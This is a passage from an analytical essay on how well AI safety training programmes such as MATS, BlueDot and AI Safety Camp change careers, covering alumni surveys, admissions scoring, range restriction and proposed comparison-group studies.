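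80,000 Hours now cites the funder's survey to support its view that AI safety would have grown much less without field-building. That may be true, but the survey is poor evidence for it, because once a field has plenty of programmes, most people in it will have been through one, whether or not they needed to.

### How the steps combine

Bergal couldn't publish the free-text answers from the surveys, so she chose several people whose work she rates highly and asked how they came to do it. An AI model summarised most of their stories. The stories don't show how often programmes succeed, but they give a good idea of how one career step leads to another.

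Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which he says left him with "no excuse anymore". At MATS in early 2023 he had time to develop a research plan and met the people he started Apollo Research with. He is sure Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS.

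Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14 and later joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours led to introductions to safety researchers, some of whom Nanda already knew but hadn't got round to approaching. After nearly accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street, Nanda spent a year on three safety internships. They produced little useful research but made a career in the field seem possible. Nanda then joined Anthropic, where Chris Olah became a mentor, and Olah's speciality turned out to suit Nanda very well.

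When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, its AI safety group was seven to ten people who talked in a dining hall once a week. He went to a workshop in California and a bootcamp on interpretability, applied for an internship at Redwood Research, and later ran the Harvard group. He now works on alignment at OpenAI, and he gives much of the credit to older students who kept nudging him to apply for things.

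If Hobbhahn needed the book, the grant and MATS, then each can truthfully be credited as necessary to Apollo's existence, but adding up those credits counts one organisation three times. Credit does overlap in practice. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, someone at Apollo wrote that the camp had brought them into the field and that several colleagues were also alumni. A funder who reads each programme's successes separately will come across Apollo repeatedly.

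The stories also involve a lot of luck. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient, went to California expecting to stay three days and stayed six weeks, because someone he met at a retreat offered him a job teaching at a bootcamp. He calls the retreat "extremely random". Organisers can put people in the same house for a weekend, but they can't plan for a meeting to lead to a job offer.

### The MATS surveys

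In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which was in summer 2023. Of those alumni, 72 (46%) responded. Among the respondents, 78% were doing alignment work, some of them independently. One alumnus who had tried living on short-term grants found it too stressful to continue.

More than half the alumni didn't reply. If none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them did, it would be about 90%. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the real figure is probably below 78%. A few late answers can also change the results a lot in a sample this small. One of the 72 respondents worked on AI capabilities, the 1.4% that MATS reported. Two more alumni gave that answer in September, too late to be counted, and including them would have raised the share to 4%.

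MATS also asked alumni about publications, and 78% (coincidentally the same figure) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% of the alumni had published anything, so the 78% is presumably a share of those who answered the question. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance that a paper wouldn't exist without the programme could reasonably answer "possibly", and someone who is nearly certain would answer "probably". Combining the two answers makes the effect look bigger than many respondents may have meant.

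Alumni report more modest benefits in their more specific answers. Ten percent of MATS alumni said the program brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% said it did so by one to six months, and 8% thought it made their work much better. LessWrong posts, which are not peer reviewed, were the most common kind of publication.

Thirty percent of alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) treats this as a sign that many of them would have entered the field anyway. People that keen would certainly have tried, but they would still have needed a supervisor, and newcomers in those years had few other ways to find one.

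MATS also asked alumni about harm, and most reported none. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another had strained relations with a doctoral supervisor by leaving to do unrelated work. A third came away feeling that there was no place for them in AI safety. Others who felt the same may not have replied.

A separate MATS follow-up covered the fellows who stayed on for the extension in spring 2024. About five months after the programme, 61% worked full-time on AI safety and another 22% did some related work. These figures are hard to compare directly with the 78% in the wider survey. MATS had selected these fellows for the extension, which might raise their results, but the follow-up separates full-time work from occasional work, and five months is a short time to find a job.

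MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. It later analysed 106 of the replies. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff.

Alumni mentioned skills most often in this analysis, although its written summary says that connections and CVs dominated and that skills were named less often. In 2024, too, alumni describing how MATS had helped them through hiring rounds mentioned skills (49%) more than credentials (38%). CVs, connections and references together make 75 mentions, which could support the summary, but an alumnus who named all three would count three times. Only two more people mentioned skills than CVs, so the safest reading is that alumni value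 both.

The 2025 employer figures are less usable. For the most recent cohort, 94% appear under AI safety organisations and 100% under frontier AI companies. Hardly anyone works full-time for both, so either the categories overlap or the data contain a mistake. MATS regards the survey as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to take part.

### Looking people up

An organiser can avoid depending on who replies by searching for every participant online. BlueDot did this for its 2022 alignment course. It also knew participants' experience and career plans from before the course, because the application form had asked about them.

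BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers all 342 people to whom it offered a place. The number working on AI safety rose from 18 when they were accepted to 123, or 36%, by 2024. According to their application forms, 85 of the 105 new people had already wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. After reading their survey answers, BlueDot judged that most of these 20 would not be in AI safety without the course.

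Those 20 people are at most 6% of those offered a place and about 16% of the alumni who ended up in the field, somewhat more than the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed in its example about BlueDot. The course cost around £440 per student and £150,000 altogether, or about £7,500 for each of the 20.

BlueDot believes it also helped the other 85 find good jobs sooner, which would make the course better value for money than this suggests. But ChatGPT came out between the two counts, which may have led some of the 20 to change their plans. BlueDot also kept such poor attendance records in 2022 that it can't be sure how much of the course any of them took.

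Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* reaches a similar figure using a different method. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and according to a note on the EA Forum version, two of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp with friends in its community. The investigator, Sam Holton, worked independently of the directors, though they and the organisers could comment on a draft.

Holton's team looked up 101 participants from three of the camps:

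1. Of the 101, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting work that came out of their camp project.
2. Some of the 21 had already done research in AI or a related field. Without them, eight people (7.9%) were left who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.
3. Holton settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

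The camp's proposed budget was $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants. Each additional researcher would therefore cost $6,000 to $60,000, with Arb's central range being $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, a one-year grant for someone to train themselves in AI safety cost about $53,000, and not every recipient becomes a researcher.

Arb also surveyed participants, but only 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, it would have been pivotal for only 1.6% of participants, and the cost per researcher would rise to between $37,000 and $187,000. Arb thinks that is too pessimistic, and it probably is, since some of the eight people found through their publications have gone on to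 places like Redwood Research.

On Arb's central estimate, the camp looks cheap even compared with the $88,737 that employers in 2024 placed on hiring their first-choice junior candidate over their second. But someone who publishes a first paper after a camp isn't yet a junior hire, and many will first need MATS or something like it, which costs much more than the camp. Arb also did not try to assess the quality of the research. Its biggest worry is that people apply to the camp because they are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have started publishing anyway. Holton had expected this to be true of virtually everyone and was surprised to find clear exceptions.

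BlueDot and Arb each found that a programme for beginners plausibly changed the careers of 6–8% of the people it admitted. Both figures rely on a reviewer's judgement, based on records, of who would have entered the field anyway, so the similarity may be partly chance. They are still much more believable than placement rates, because the reviewers tried to exclude those people.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine more advanced fellowships, including MATS and the fellowship at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. He counted roughly 80% of them as still working in AI safety. Readers were surprised that the figure was so high, and when one asked how he had defined working in AI safety, he said he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that about 30 people (4.5%) worked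 at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. The dataset leaves out anyone who doesn't list a fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less inclined to list one.

Clay's figures on repeat fellowships are firmer. Of the 647 alumni, 139 (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) did another after the one he was looking at. He thought this inefficient, because all nine programmes are meant to lead to a job. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20% of alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% at MATS. A commenter saw nothing wrong with repeating, since some people need six months of supervised work to change careers and others need three. Either way, around a fifth of these alumni may be counted in the success figures of two or more programmes.

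Kairos also used public information to count about 80 people in full-time jobs. It had an AI agent search for everyone who had taken part in its programmes, and staff then checked each person the agent found. This avoids the response problem. Kairos argues that it is largely responsible for most of the 80 careers, because many of these people had dealt with no other AI safety programme. That reduces double counting, but it doesn't show that they needed Kairos, since someone who goes straight from one part-time project to a job may have been nearly ready at the start. The announcement also doesn't give the total number of past participants, so readers can't judge how good a result 80 is.

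ML4Good runs eight-day bootcamps in several countries, and applicants must agree to complete surveys afterwards. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there at the time, told Gaspar in an interview that the founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp in 2022, and that the bootcamp was the cheapest way to persuade people to take up AI safety full-time. She gave no numbers for the comparison. An average camp costs about €30,000 for 20 people. If ML4Good changed careers at the same rate as Arb found at AI Safety Camp, each career change would cost €15,000–30,000.

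It would be hard to tell from placements alone how much the training helped. ML4Good chooses its 20 participants from 130–150 applicants, and its interviews focus on motivation and future plans, which count for more than technical background. That is sensible if the aim is to help people who will use the training, but it makes a large selection effect likely.

### Mentors, peers and meeting in person

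Participants can judge which parts of a programme helped better than whether they needed it, and they largely agree that the people they met helped. In MATS's 2024 survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The mentors whom alumni found less useful were mostly short of time or new to the role. At AI Safety Camp, the typical respondent had been in contact with five other participants since the camp ended. In the 2020 survey, respondents gave conversations with specific people twice as much credit as everything they had read.

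The career stories fit this too. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, thinks he probably owes the job to a conversation with its chief executive in a hot tub at a student retreat. A reader commenting on *My experience at ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* had just attended a camp in France and said they left with contacts, friends and a step-by-step plan, which they had lacked before.

Organisers have drawn the same conclusion. Kairos thinks short residential workshops are the best way it knows to get people to change jobs once they have heard the arguments. Bergal suspects that people who have only read about the subject online start to see a new career as a real possibility when they spend time with others at the same stage. She adds that an event can help people even if it isn't outstanding, whereas most writing reaches hardly anyone.

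The case for meeting in person is weaker than the case for mentors and peers. Someone who gives up a week and travels to a camp is probably more committed than someone who signs up for a video call, so in-person programmes would have better results even if the format made no difference. The three camps that Arb studied and BlueDot's course were entirely online, yet they seem to have changed some careers at a modest cost. Online courses may be good for finding people and residential ones for getting them to commit, as Kairos believes, but no follow-up has compared similar people in the two formats.

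Alumni also can't say much about displacement. A MATS fellow who gets a job may know that a mentor's reference helped, but usually won't know who came second or whether that person would have done the work as well. The employer might know, but none of these follow-ups asked employers.

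## Admissions records: can programmes pick the right people?

Alumni surveys leave out the people a programme turned away, some of whom the field could have used. MATS (2026) reviewed the application records of five cohorts to see how well it had chosen participants. It concluded that selecting people from applications is "fundamentally noisy" and that trying to perfect the process wasn't worthwhile.

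### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Groups of mentors, which MATS calls streams, used to review their own applicants. For its tenth cohort, which started in summer 2026, MATS moved most of the sifting to a central process with three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose research tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
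2. Language models scored the remaining applications against written criteria. In the empirical track, by far the largest, a formula combined the scores into one composite, and the highest scorers went through.
3. Applicants chose particular streams, and each stream ranked the ones it wanted, sometimes after an interview or a work test.

In MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed the first stage and 804 reached the third. Most rejections came at the second stage, where MATS used language models' scores to reject 1,187 people. Streams later ranked 189 people. MATS made offers to 126 of them (5.7% of all applicants) and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

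The composite comes from two formulas, which MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* sets out:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Research skills carry 50% of the weight, but MATS discounts them if the applicant's experience isn't directly relevant to the chosen streams. The relevance factor is 1 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. Technical execution carries 35%, which the second formula divides into 17.5% for machine-learning engineering, 10.5% for software engineering and 7% for mathematics. Soft skills carry the remaining 15%.

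Lena is an invented applicant who is finishing a doctorate in physics. The composite runs from 0 to 4, so suppose the individual scores do too. She gets 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills. Her research experience is adjacent.

- Research: 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 = 1.275
- Technical execution: 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.7, and 0.35 × 2.7 = 0.945
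- Soft skills: 0.15 × 2 = 0.30

Her composite is 2.52, slightly above the average of 2.46 for empirical applicants in the third stage. The discount for adjacent experience lowered it by more than a drop in her mathematics score from 4 to 1 would have.

MATS chose the weights for the five scores in its composite by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would best have predicted how the streams ranked 480 applicants. The weight on mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, and the weight on machine-learning engineering fell to zero. But weighting all five scores equally predicted the rankings as well as the official formula did, so the exact weights hardly matter.

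### The coding test

Applicants to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same coding test, made by the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether MATS later admitted them and how highly mentors rated those who took part.

The measure for admission is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The measure for ratings is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

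| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Admitted | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 (0.63–0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were clearly more likely to get in, but their mentors rated them no higher than other participants. MATS calls this a robust finding and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

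Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the mission. Coding test scores correlated negatively with mission alignment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This is more likely to be because strong coders could get in with less evidence of commitment than because learning to code makes people care less about AI safety. The same selection effect could be making the test look less useful than it is.

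### Range restriction

MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Applicants with poor coding scores usually got in because something else in their application was very good, such as a research paper, while those with excellent scores could get in with a weaker record. The low scorers' other strengths made up for their coding, so the test looks less useful than it would if MATS had admitted people at random.

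This is a form of range restriction. When a programme selects people by score, it sees later results only for a narrower range of scores, which usually weakens the correlation between the scores and those results.

Selection can greatly weaken the correlation between a test score and later performance among those admitted. Suppose coding and research scores are uncorrelated among applicants, and each has a correlation of 0.30 with later performance. A programme adds the two scores and admits the top 8%. If both scores and performance follow a bell curve, the correlation between coding and performance among those admitted is only about 0.07. A programme with 70 fellows could not distinguish that from zero, even though the coding score made up half of the total used to admit them.

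The coding test had less influence on admission at MATS than in this example, so range restriction probably hid less of its value. The three correlations average about −0.09, which would be surprising if the test strongly predicted performance but is consistent with it being mildly useful or useless.

MATS's composite score shows a similar drop. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite's AUC for predicting who gets ranked is 0.82 among all empirical applicants but 0.68 among those who reached the third stage. The 0.82 is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide whose applications the streams saw.

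The composite was no better than the coding test at predicting applicants' scores on an external work test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* analyses 87 applicants who took a five-hour research-engineering test for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together. Their scores had a correlation of 0.05 with the composite and 0.15 with the coding test, and neither is distinguishable from zero. MATS points out that all 87 had already passed several selection stages, so the correlations would probably be higher across the whole applicant pool. The same reasoning should apply to the coding test, yet MATS wants to drop that test and keep the composite.

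Some evidence supports the coding test. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 applicants reached the third stage of the 2026 process because their coding scores were in the top 10%. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. MATS instead compares the 14 with the lowest-scoring people who got through in the normal way, none of whom the streams ranked. But those people had an average composite score of 0.06 out of 4, so low that the data may contain a mistake. The 14 also had above-average composite scores, so the streams may have liked them for reasons other than coding.

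MATS could learn more by giving one cohort the test and hiding the scores from everyone involved in admissions until the ratings were in. Coding skill would still affect admission indirectly, since good coders tend to have other strengths that reviewers like, but there would be much less range restriction.

### How much does an application reveal?

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well all the application data together predict ratings. The data explained 8% of the variation in ratings (R²) for 57 fellows in the seventh cohort, 34% for 67 in the eighth and 26% for 55 in the ninth. MATS's overview summarises the results as "at most ~25%", which doesn't match the figure for the eighth cohort.

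The published figures are too high, because a model with many inputs will fit some of the noise in a small group. MATS lists about nine inputs for the eighth and ninth cohorts, and nine columns of random numbers would explain 14% of the variation among 67 people on average. The standard correction lowers 0.34 to about 0.23 and 0.26 to about 0.12. So the 25% limit may be roughly right for the people MATS admitted, although applications could predict more across the whole applicant pool because of range restriction.

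The ratings are also limited because the four scores overlap. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the scores. A mentor who rates a fellow highly on one tends to rate them highly on the others. This could be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score, or good researchers may be good at most of the things being rated.

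MATS also has reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes, but the grades hardly agree with mentors' assessments. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between them of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. The grades are no better at predicting who goes on to publish. Since two assessments of the same person's work during the programme agree so little, it isn't surprising that an application from months earlier predicts neither very well.

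Changes in procedure haven't made much difference to the ratings. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for the sixth to ninth cohorts. The share of fellows rated 8 or above was 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%. The ninth cohort, the first with some central review, did best on both measures, but MATS doesn't count this as a clear improvement. Mentors may also judge fellows against each other, which would keep the average level even if the fellows were getting better or worse.

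It is too early to know whether language models choose better than people did, because the 2026 fellows had not yet been rated when MATS did the analysis. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests part of the new method on two older cohorts. Four scores from the earlier central review explained 16% and 18% of the variation in the two cohorts' ratings. Counts of skills that a language model picked out of CVs explained 5% and 6%, about as much as random numbers would. MATS says the comparison is unfair to the new process, which does much more than count skills.

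Applicants use language models too. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, a detector flagged at least one answer as AI-written in 37% of the applications it checked. Streams ranked 5% of applicants whose main essay the detector flagged, compared with 10% of applicants whose essay looked human-written. The detector makes mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English.

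MATS also recommends telling streams which applicants have a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows with such a reference had slightly higher ratings, but that the reference did not improve on predictions from the central review scores. Highlighting these references would help people who already know someone in the field, without good evidence that they make better fellows.

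### Student groups and first impressions

Student groups had run into the same problem earlier, on a smaller scale. The effective altruism group at Yale used to score applicants for its introductory fellowship, a weekly discussion course, and advised other groups to be selective. Its organisers then noticed that a few people who had barely got in had become some of the most involved members. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside compared application scores with later involvement and found no correlation. They stopped advising groups to be selective if they had room for every applicant.

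Range restriction also complicates this result. Woodside, posting as ThomasW, replied that applicants had already filled in a form, done some reading and turned up for an interview. Interview scores might have been useful if the group had interviewed anyone who left an email address, but they did little to narrow down those who remained.

The group at the London School of Economics (LSE), which rejected about 60% of its applicants, got more mixed results. Total application scores explained about 35% of the variation in how well the admitted students did. Nearly all the useful information came from the interview, a group discussion much like the course itself. The scores readers gave written applications for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment didn't predict overall performance. The sample was small, but the result supports assessing applicants by watching them do something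 close to the real work.

LSE's figures also show a selection effect. Applicants who got in were more likely to take part in the group's other activities, but the difference disappeared once the organisers took application scores into account.

Experienced researchers also misjudge newcomers. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) includes an exercise in which an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher gave each person two ratings out of ten, one for how promising they had seemed when they met and one for how promising they seemed at the time of the exercise. The average change was 0.05, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall.

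Individual ratings changed much more. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, so about a third of people moved up or down by more than that. Most ratings fell between 5 and 8, so 1.37 points is nearly half of that range. If the changes follow a bell curve, someone first rated a point below another person would have overtaken them about 30% of the time. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

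The researcher was guessing at impressions from years earlier and didn't take the numbers too seriously. Knowing how people turned out probably made the remembered impressions more accurate than the original ones, so the true changes may have been larger.

### Where to draw the line

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. At a rate that low, a programme needs very accurate scores to pick out the best applicants. Suppose scores explain 25% of the variation in performance across all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5% by score. Assuming scores and performance follow bell curves, those admitted would perform about one standard deviation above the average applicant, so selection would be well worth doing. But only about a quarter of them would be among the top 5% of performers, so the programme would have rejected about three-quarters of that group.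 An applicant from the next 5% by score would outperform a randomly chosen fellow about 40% of the time.

Applicants just above and just below the admissions cutoff differ so little that comparing them can help to measure a programme's effect. This small difference also means a programme could grow without lowering its standards much. In the same example, doubling the intake would lower fellows' average performance from 1.03 to 0.88 standard deviations above the applicant average.

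The shortage of supervisors that employers described to MATS Research is an obvious obstacle, but MATS could have found supervisors for many more people in winter 2024–25 if it had had the resources and been willing to use mentors whom its advisers rated lower. According to MATS's account of how it chose mentors, 87 researchers offered to take 223 fellows between them, for a cohort of 80.

A strict cut-off makes sense only where scores separate people well. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of the third-stage pool, and claims this would exclude nobody "who had a real chance". MATS's figures contradict this, since a cut-off at the 40th percentile would have excluded 33 of the 130 people the streams ranked. Streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2% and 28% of applicants in the five lowest tenths of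 the pool, starting from the bottom.

Some of these low scorers probably reached the third stage by other routes. Neel Nanda, for example, runs a separate selection process. Fourteen of his trainees had failed the second stage, and streams ranked eight of them. Mentors who have watched someone work may know things that a score based on written materials doesn't reflect.

MATS uses a more flexible rule to choose mentors. Its advisers rate candidates out of ten, and MATS generally accepts those rated 7 or more and picks some of those between 5 and 7 to get a wider range of research. It could choose fellows the same way, accepting the clearly strong applicants and choosing among the middle group for variety or by lottery. MATS already believes that fine distinctions among its top applicants are largely guesswork.

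### Rejected applicants

A rejection from a programme this selective is weak evidence of someone's ability, but people take it seriously. LawrenceC has spoken to several people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar programme turned them down. Others never apply because they assume they would be rejected.

The essay gives examples of people who kept going. OpenAI twice rejected LawrenceC's internship application without an interview. Beth Barnes thinks she probably missed the usual pass mark on the coding test for a machine-learning bootcamp, but she later ran the evaluations project that became METR. Like the alumni's career stories, these examples come only from people who succeeded.

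Reapplying seems worthwhile. About a quarter of the 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15% of these returning applicants, compared with 6% of new ones. Among those who reached the third stage, streams ranked 26% of returning applicants and 15% of new ones. Returning applicants may have improved, or learned how to write the application, or they may mostly be people who came close the first time. MATS can't tell which, because the form asked only whether they had applied before.

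Selection also takes applicants' time. The 87 people who took the five-hour work test together spent about 435 hours on it, and that stream made offers to six of them. Other streams ranked some of the rest, but a programme that asks for this much work could at least pass the results on.

Most rejection letters in the field encourage people to apply again, which is poor advice for someone who would suit a different kind of programme. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, depending on why it turned the person down, and invites some overqualified applicants to teach instead. Horizon's career accelerator pays for its strongest rejected applicants to attend a workshop in Washington. The 63 people on MATS's waiting list would learn far more from one sentence telling them that a mentor had wanted to work with them than from a standard rejection.

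## Comparison groups: what would have happened otherwise?

A programme can estimate what its fellows would have done without it by finding out what became of similar people who didn't take part. AI safety programmes have hardly tried this. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to the field, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and the Horizon Fellowship. She used AI to find their claims and then checked every figure against the programme's own page.

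| What the programme publishes | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison with rejected applicants or any other group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

By her count, at least $70 million has gone into such programmes, and the best-funded tended to give the fewest details. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, gives its 90% placement rate only in recruitment posts. The audit is a little unfair to BlueDot, which did report how many people its follow-up of the 2022 course covered and tried to exclude those already heading for AI safety.

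AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded programmes, is the only one that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money. He added that Coefficient Giving has made several detailed internal studies of MATS, none of them public. If so, the main funder knows more than the audit suggests, but nobody else can check the studies' methods. The audit soon prompted ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17 programmes audited, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good also said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

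### Two questions about every placement

A placement rate doesn't show whether graduates would have entered the field anyway, or whether their employers would have found someone equally good. Suppose a programme places 100 people, 30 of whom would otherwise have stayed out of the field. If half the employers of those 30 would have hired someone just as good, only 15 placements improved an employer's staff.

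Following up rejected applicants helps answer the first question. Answering the second requires asking employers, preferably when they hire, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. The only organisation Thomas-Walters found coming close to this was 80,000 Hours, which reported that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the candidate. Employers could also estimate how much searching a programme saved them, which is a benefit even if the graduate would have entered the field anyway.

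Displacement can also distort the answer to the first question. Suppose 20 equally good people want 10 jobs, a fellowship admits 10 of them, and employers hire all the fellows. Comparing the fellows with the rejected applicants would suggest that the fellowship raised employment from 0% to 100%, but 10 of the same 20 people would have had those jobs without it. The error could be large in AI safety, where fellows and rejected applicants often compete for the same few junior research posts.

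### People just above and below the line

Differences in outcomes between fellows and everyone a programme rejected would mostly reflect reviewers' selection of stronger applications rather than the programme's effect. Thomas-Walters recommends regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it. Noise in application scores helps, because a difference of a point or two around the cut-off is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

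Take an invented fellowship that scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 80 or more.

1. The evaluators choose an outcome before they see any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. They look up everyone who scored between 70 and 90.
3. They plot the outcome against the score and fit a line on each side of 80. Among rejected applicants, the share working in AI safety rises from 30% at a score of 70 to 40% just below 80. Among fellows, it rises from 60% at 80 to 70% at 90.
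4. They measure the jump at 80. It is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points, which is the estimated effect of the fellowship on someone at the cut-off.
5. They check that people on the two sides had similar experience beforehand. They also look for a cluster of applicants just above 80, which would suggest that reviewers had nudged their favourites over the line.

Comparing the average fellow in this range (65%) with the average rejected applicant (35%) would show a difference of 30 percentage points, but ten of those points come from selection.

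Few programmes stick to their cut-off exactly, because some people decline their places and some low scorers get in by another route. Evaluators account for this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cut-off by the jump in participation. If scoring above the cut-off raises the chance of taking part from 10% to 60% and the chance of a safety job by 10 percentage points, the effect on people whose admission depended on the cut-off is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 percentage points.

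MATS has no single cut-off, because each stream ranks its own applicants. Evaluators could line up the rankings at each stream's last offer and compare the last few people admitted with the first few on the waiting list, all of whom a mentor wanted.

Most of the data already exist. Programmes have kept applicants' scores, and LinkedIn and conference proceedings show many of the outcomes. But applicants supplied their details to get a place, not to take part in a study. Thomas-Walters says a programme needs either their new consent or a documented legal justification, and should use pseudonyms in place of applicants' names when it analyses the records.

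A programme could also analyse its old records privately and publish the results only if they were flattering. One remedy is to publish the plan before anyone sees the data, and to have the jobs classified by someone who doesn't know which applicants got in.

### How many people would it take?

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The table shows how many people a study needs to meet both standards if 80% of fellows end up in safety jobs.

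| Share of the comparison group in safety jobs | People per group, simple comparison | People on each side of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39 | about 160 |
| 60% | 82 | about 330 |
| 70% | 294 | about 1,200 |

The last column is four times the one before it because regression discontinuity uses the height of each fitted line at the cut-off. The cut-off is at the edge of the data, where a fitted line is least certain. The factor of four assumes straight lines and evenly spread scores.

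ARENA admits about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16, so neither could detect even a 30-point effect from one cohort. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and would need at least three cohorts of that size to detect a 20-point effect with a cut-off design, and about ten to detect a 10-point effect.

Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling several programmes. The result would be an average, so a funder couldn't use it to decide which programme to expand. As a fallback, she suggests simply comparing fellows with near-miss applicants, which needs fewer people but doesn't remove all of the selection effect. A funder also doesn't have to insist on the 5% standard. An estimate of 15 points, give or take 15, would be more useful for deciding on a grant than a placement rate with no comparison.

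### Fellowships in government

Other fields have run studies of this kind. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 applicants to four US public service fellowships, including the Presidential Management Fellows Program. It compared fellows with finalists who received no offer or no placement, using up to 19 years of job history from public professional profiles.

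The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. If government employment rose from 10% to 70% among fellows and from 10% to 40% among finalists, the estimate would be 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points.

Those percentages are invented, but the study did find a 30-point gap in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but was still there eight years after the fellowships began. Of the finalists, 57% also worked in government at some point, so much of the effect was probably on when people entered government and how long they stayed. Finalists were more likely than fellows to work in education, professional services or other private jobs.

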